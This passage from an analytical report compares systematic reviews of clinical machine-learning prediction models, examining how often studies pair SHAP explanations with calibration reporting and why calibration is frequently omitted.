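| Long-term death | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Death, period unspecified or variable | 20 | 18 | 7 | 5–7 |
| Several outcomes | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
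| Outcomes other than death | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 64 | 38 | 28–38 |

Neither of the two studies of early death reported calibration, and only one explained its model. At least one study in the review therefore did neither, which raises the minimum from 27 to 28.

Between 28 and 38 of the 75 sepsis studies (37% to 51%) therefore both explained their model and reported calibration. Of the 64 studies that explained their model, 26 to 36 (41% to 56%), or roughly half, did not report calibration.

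The totals cannot show whether researchers who explain their models are more careful about calibration than those who don't, because anywhere from none to 10 of the 11 studies that didn't explain their models may have reported calibration.

Studies reported calibration less often when the prediction had no clear time limit. Of the 17 studies of death within 28 or 30 days, 11 reported it, compared with 7 of the 20 with an unspecified or variable period. One possible reason is that researchers can't properly compare a predicted 30% risk of death with observed deaths without a fixed period. SHAP doesn't require a fixed period, and 18 of those 20 studies explained their models, at least 11 of them without reporting calibration.

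These figures cover explanations of every kind. Mazza and colleagues found that SHAP was the most common method, ahead of other importance rankings and LIME, but did not report how many studies used it. Since 37 of the 75 studies lacked calibration, we can be certain that at least one had both SHAP and calibration only if more than 37 used SHAP. That is plausible because 44 of the studies relied mainly on boosting models, but it is a guess.

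There is also no count of how many studies report confidence intervals. The closest evidence is that most studies comparing a model with a conventional severity score gave no measure of uncertainty for the difference in AUC.

The 75 studies are also not fully independent, because 69 of them used some version of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records. The results may partly reflect the habits of researchers who work with that database, and they provide little evidence about models that hospitals develop using their own patients' data.

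### Totals from other fields

Three more reviews give some of the relevant numbers. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 studies of outcomes after surgery. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered 98 models from 77 studies that predict or detect infected surgical wounds. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (Solano-Sandi, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of sarcopenia, a disorder involving loss of muscle mass and strength.

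A dash means that the review's main results give no total. A range in the last column is what the separate totals allow.

| Field | Dates covered | Studies | SHAP | Calibration | AUC interval | SHAP and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Search to April 2026 | 75 | – (64 with any explanation) | 38 | – | – (28–38 with any explanation) |
| Surgical outcomes | January 2013 to June 2023 | 190 | 26 | 39 | – | 0–26 |
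| Surgical site infection | January 2010 to July 2026 | 77 | 30 of 98 models | – ("rarely evaluated") | – | – |
| Sarcopenia | Search to February 2026 | 28 | At least 4 | 10 | – | 0–10 |
| Amyloid heart disease | Search to August 2026 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Of 190 surgical studies, 26 used SHAP and 39 reported calibration, so at most 26 (14%) did both. If the two were unrelated, about 5 studies would be expected to do both. The combination was uncommon largely because SHAP and calibration were each uncommon. These totals do not show how many of the SHAP studies reported calibration, which could be all of them or none. However, 56 studies explained their models by any method, so at least 17 of those did not report calibration.

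The infection review does not give a total for calibration, but Sun and colleagues included only models that came with an explanation, so their remark that calibration was "rarely evaluated" applies to explained models. The separate totals in other reviews do not show how often explained models were checked for calibration. The remark is not specific to SHAP. Researchers used SHAP to explain 27 of the models that Sun and colleagues classed as black boxes and another three Bayesian models, but many of the rest were regressions explained with coefficients.

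For sarcopenia, the table of methods in Solano-Sandi and colleagues shows three studies that used SHAP or other Shapley values to select predictors, and the title of a fourth mentions SHAP values. The true number may be higher, because Solano-Sandi and colleagues did not count studies that reported explanations, and their table was not designed to record how researchers explained the finished model.

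The AUC was available for 23 of the 28 studies, sensitivity for 22, specificity for 20 and precision for 17. Only ten studies reported calibration, and six reported a decision curve, which plots net benefit across thresholds.

The share of studies in the table that report calibration ranges from 2 in 28 to 38 in 75, so a single percentage for "clinical machine learning" would depend mostly on which fields it included.

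### What counts as an explanation or as calibration

Part of the difference between fields comes from the reviewers' definitions. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) found some form of explanation in 61 of 121 studies (50%). They counted a logistic regression with published coefficients as explained, so a study could qualify without any extra analysis. Their figure is therefore not quite comparable with the 85% for sepsis. Neither figure measures how often studies used SHAP, which accounted for fewer than half of the explained studies in the surgical review.

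Calibration is even more elastic. The amyloid review shows how much the count depends on the rule:

| Rule | Reports that qualify (of 28) |
|---|---|
| The entry lists a calibration slope or intercept | 0 |
| Explicit assessment of predicted probabilities | 2 |
| Any entry about calibration, predicted probabilities over time or predictive values | 5 |

The three extra reports in the last row would be false positives. One followed predicted probabilities over time and another estimated how predictive values would change with how common the disease was, but neither formally compared predicted risks with outcomes. A keyword search for "calibration" would have counted the third, which calibrated the brightness of ultrasound images, not predicted risks.

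Mazza and colleagues defined calibration reporting broadly. They accepted calibration curves, slopes, Brier scores and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and gives a p-value for the mismatch with observed events. They also accepted qualitative statements, so the 38 could include studies that only described their model as well calibrated. A stricter definition could lower that number but not raise it, and fewer studies might then count as reporting both calibration and explanations.

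Studies in the surgical review usually reported calibration as a plot or a Brier score. A Brier score alone does not show whether predicted risks were too high or too low, so probably fewer than 39 studies showed this.

Studies can score well on a reporting guideline without reporting calibration. Solano-Sandi and colleagues judged that all 28 sarcopenia studies met TRIPOD+AI item 12e, on performance measures, although only 10 reported calibration, because the item mentions calibration only as an example. Adherence scores can also understate what studies report. A study that gives a confidence interval for its AUC but no subgroup results could fail item 23a, so an adherence rate of zero for that item would not mean that no study gave an interval.

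Some reviews leave calibration out of the measures they pool. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, set out to pool sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and the AUC from 50 studies in 17 specialties. Their table of model characteristics has a column for explanation tools but none for calibration.

Such a column could have helped readers interpret one study in that table. Du and colleagues used SHAP with a model for gestational diabetes and found that non-white patients needed a lower decision threshold for unbiased performance. This could happen if the model underestimated those patients' risk, and separate calibration curves for each group would show whether it did.

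### Has reporting improved?

The surgical review is the best guide to earlier practice because it only covers studies published up to June 2023. Of those studies, 29% included explanations and 21% reported calibration. In the sepsis review, which runs to 2026, 85% included explanations and 51% reported calibration. Taken at face value, these figures show that both practices have become more common and that the gap between them has grown from 9 to 35 percentage points.

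That comparison is too weak to establish a trend. The sepsis studies mostly use the same public database and tend to use boosting models, while the surgical studies mostly used private records and a wider mix of methods. The sepsis reviewers also accepted qualitative statements about calibration. Only 36% of the sarcopenia studies, which were published between 2021 and 2026, reported calibration, so recent work is not uniformly better.

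A fair test would apply one definition to one field, year by year. The amyloid review comes closest, but its numbers are very small. The two reports it found with calibration date from 2025 or 2026, but so do many of its reports without calibration.

### Why calibration is left out

Small samples may explain some of the missing calibration results. Thirteen of the 28 sarcopenia studies had fewer than 200 participants, and the smallest had 24, which would make a calibration curve close to meaningless. In surgery, small samples can explain only a minority of the omissions. Of the 190 studies, 151 did not report calibration and only 31 had fewer than 500 patients, so at least 120 studies with 500 or more patients left it out. Small samples are also a poor reason to publish a SHAP ranking instead, since the shortage of data affects the ranking too.

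Lack of effort or software explains little of the missing calibration either. A calibration curve needs only the predicted risks and outcomes already used to calculate an AUC. In the sepsis review, 64 studies had an AUC and 38 had calibration, so at least 26 had an AUC without calibration. SHAP takes more computing than a calibration curve, although popular packages include it. Mazza and colleagues think researchers in this field choose boosting models so often partly because these models are compatible with SHAP.

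A better explanation is that many researchers treat prediction as sorting patients into two groups. The sarcopenia review lists the output of 23 of its 28 models as "binary classification", and a model that returns only yes or no has no predicted risk to calibrate. But that label partly reflects the review's entry criteria. Because 10 studies reported calibration, at least 5 of the 23 models must also have produced probabilities. Studies that had probabilities but published only sensitivity and specificity left out the information a doctor would need to choose a different threshold.

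Study design also affects how useful it is to report calibration, particularly for diagnosis. Researchers often collect about as many patients with a disease as without it, which is efficient for learning to tell them apart, but the predicted risks then reflect the proportion of disease in the study rather than in practice. Suppose half of the development patients have the disease but only 2% of the people who will be screened do. The odds of disease fall from 1 to 1/49, so a predicted risk of 80%, which is odds of 4, should become odds of 4/49, or 7.5%, if the patients are otherwise similar. Readers would therefore learn little about calibration in screening from calibration in the balanced sample. This is a reasonable justification for leaving calibration out of an early study of whether a scan contains a useful signal, but not once someone proposes to show the percentage to doctors.

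Balancing the data after collecting it creates the same distortion, and the omission is harder to defend. Of the 190 surgical studies, 45 added or removed patients in the training data to even out the two groups. Only 39 of the 190 reported calibration, so at least 6 changed the balance without showing what happened to the predicted risks. In the sarcopenia review, none of the studies that resampled compared performance before and after.

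Some researchers may believe that a SHAP explanation already covers calibration. Dong and colleagues write that explainability lets clinicians "evaluate prediction reliability", as well as understand the model and detect bias. If authors and reviewers take reliability to include calibration, a SHAP plot could replace a calibration curve in a paper. The totals are compatible with this but are not a test of it, which would require knowing whether studies with SHAP omit calibration more often than similar studies without SHAP.

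Weak enforcement probably also contributes. Mazza and colleagues rated overall reporting as good in 41 of the 75 sepsis studies, but only 38 of the 75 reported calibration, so at least three received a good rating without it. Authors have little incentive to add a result that might look bad when a paper can do well without it. Some may have measured calibration, found it poor and left it out, which no review of published papers can detect.

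Better counts would take little extra work. Mazza and colleagues and Sun and colleagues extracted both explanation methods and calibration from every study, so each team could publish the overlap by adding one line to a table. Reviewers could also start with papers that contain SHAP plots, as Kim and colleagues did in 2024 to study how authors chose which predictors to display. If about half of such papers report calibration, a random sample of 96 would estimate the share to within 10 percentage points. Reviewers could also record whether the calibration results have confidence intervals and whether the SHAP values and calibration results are for the same model.
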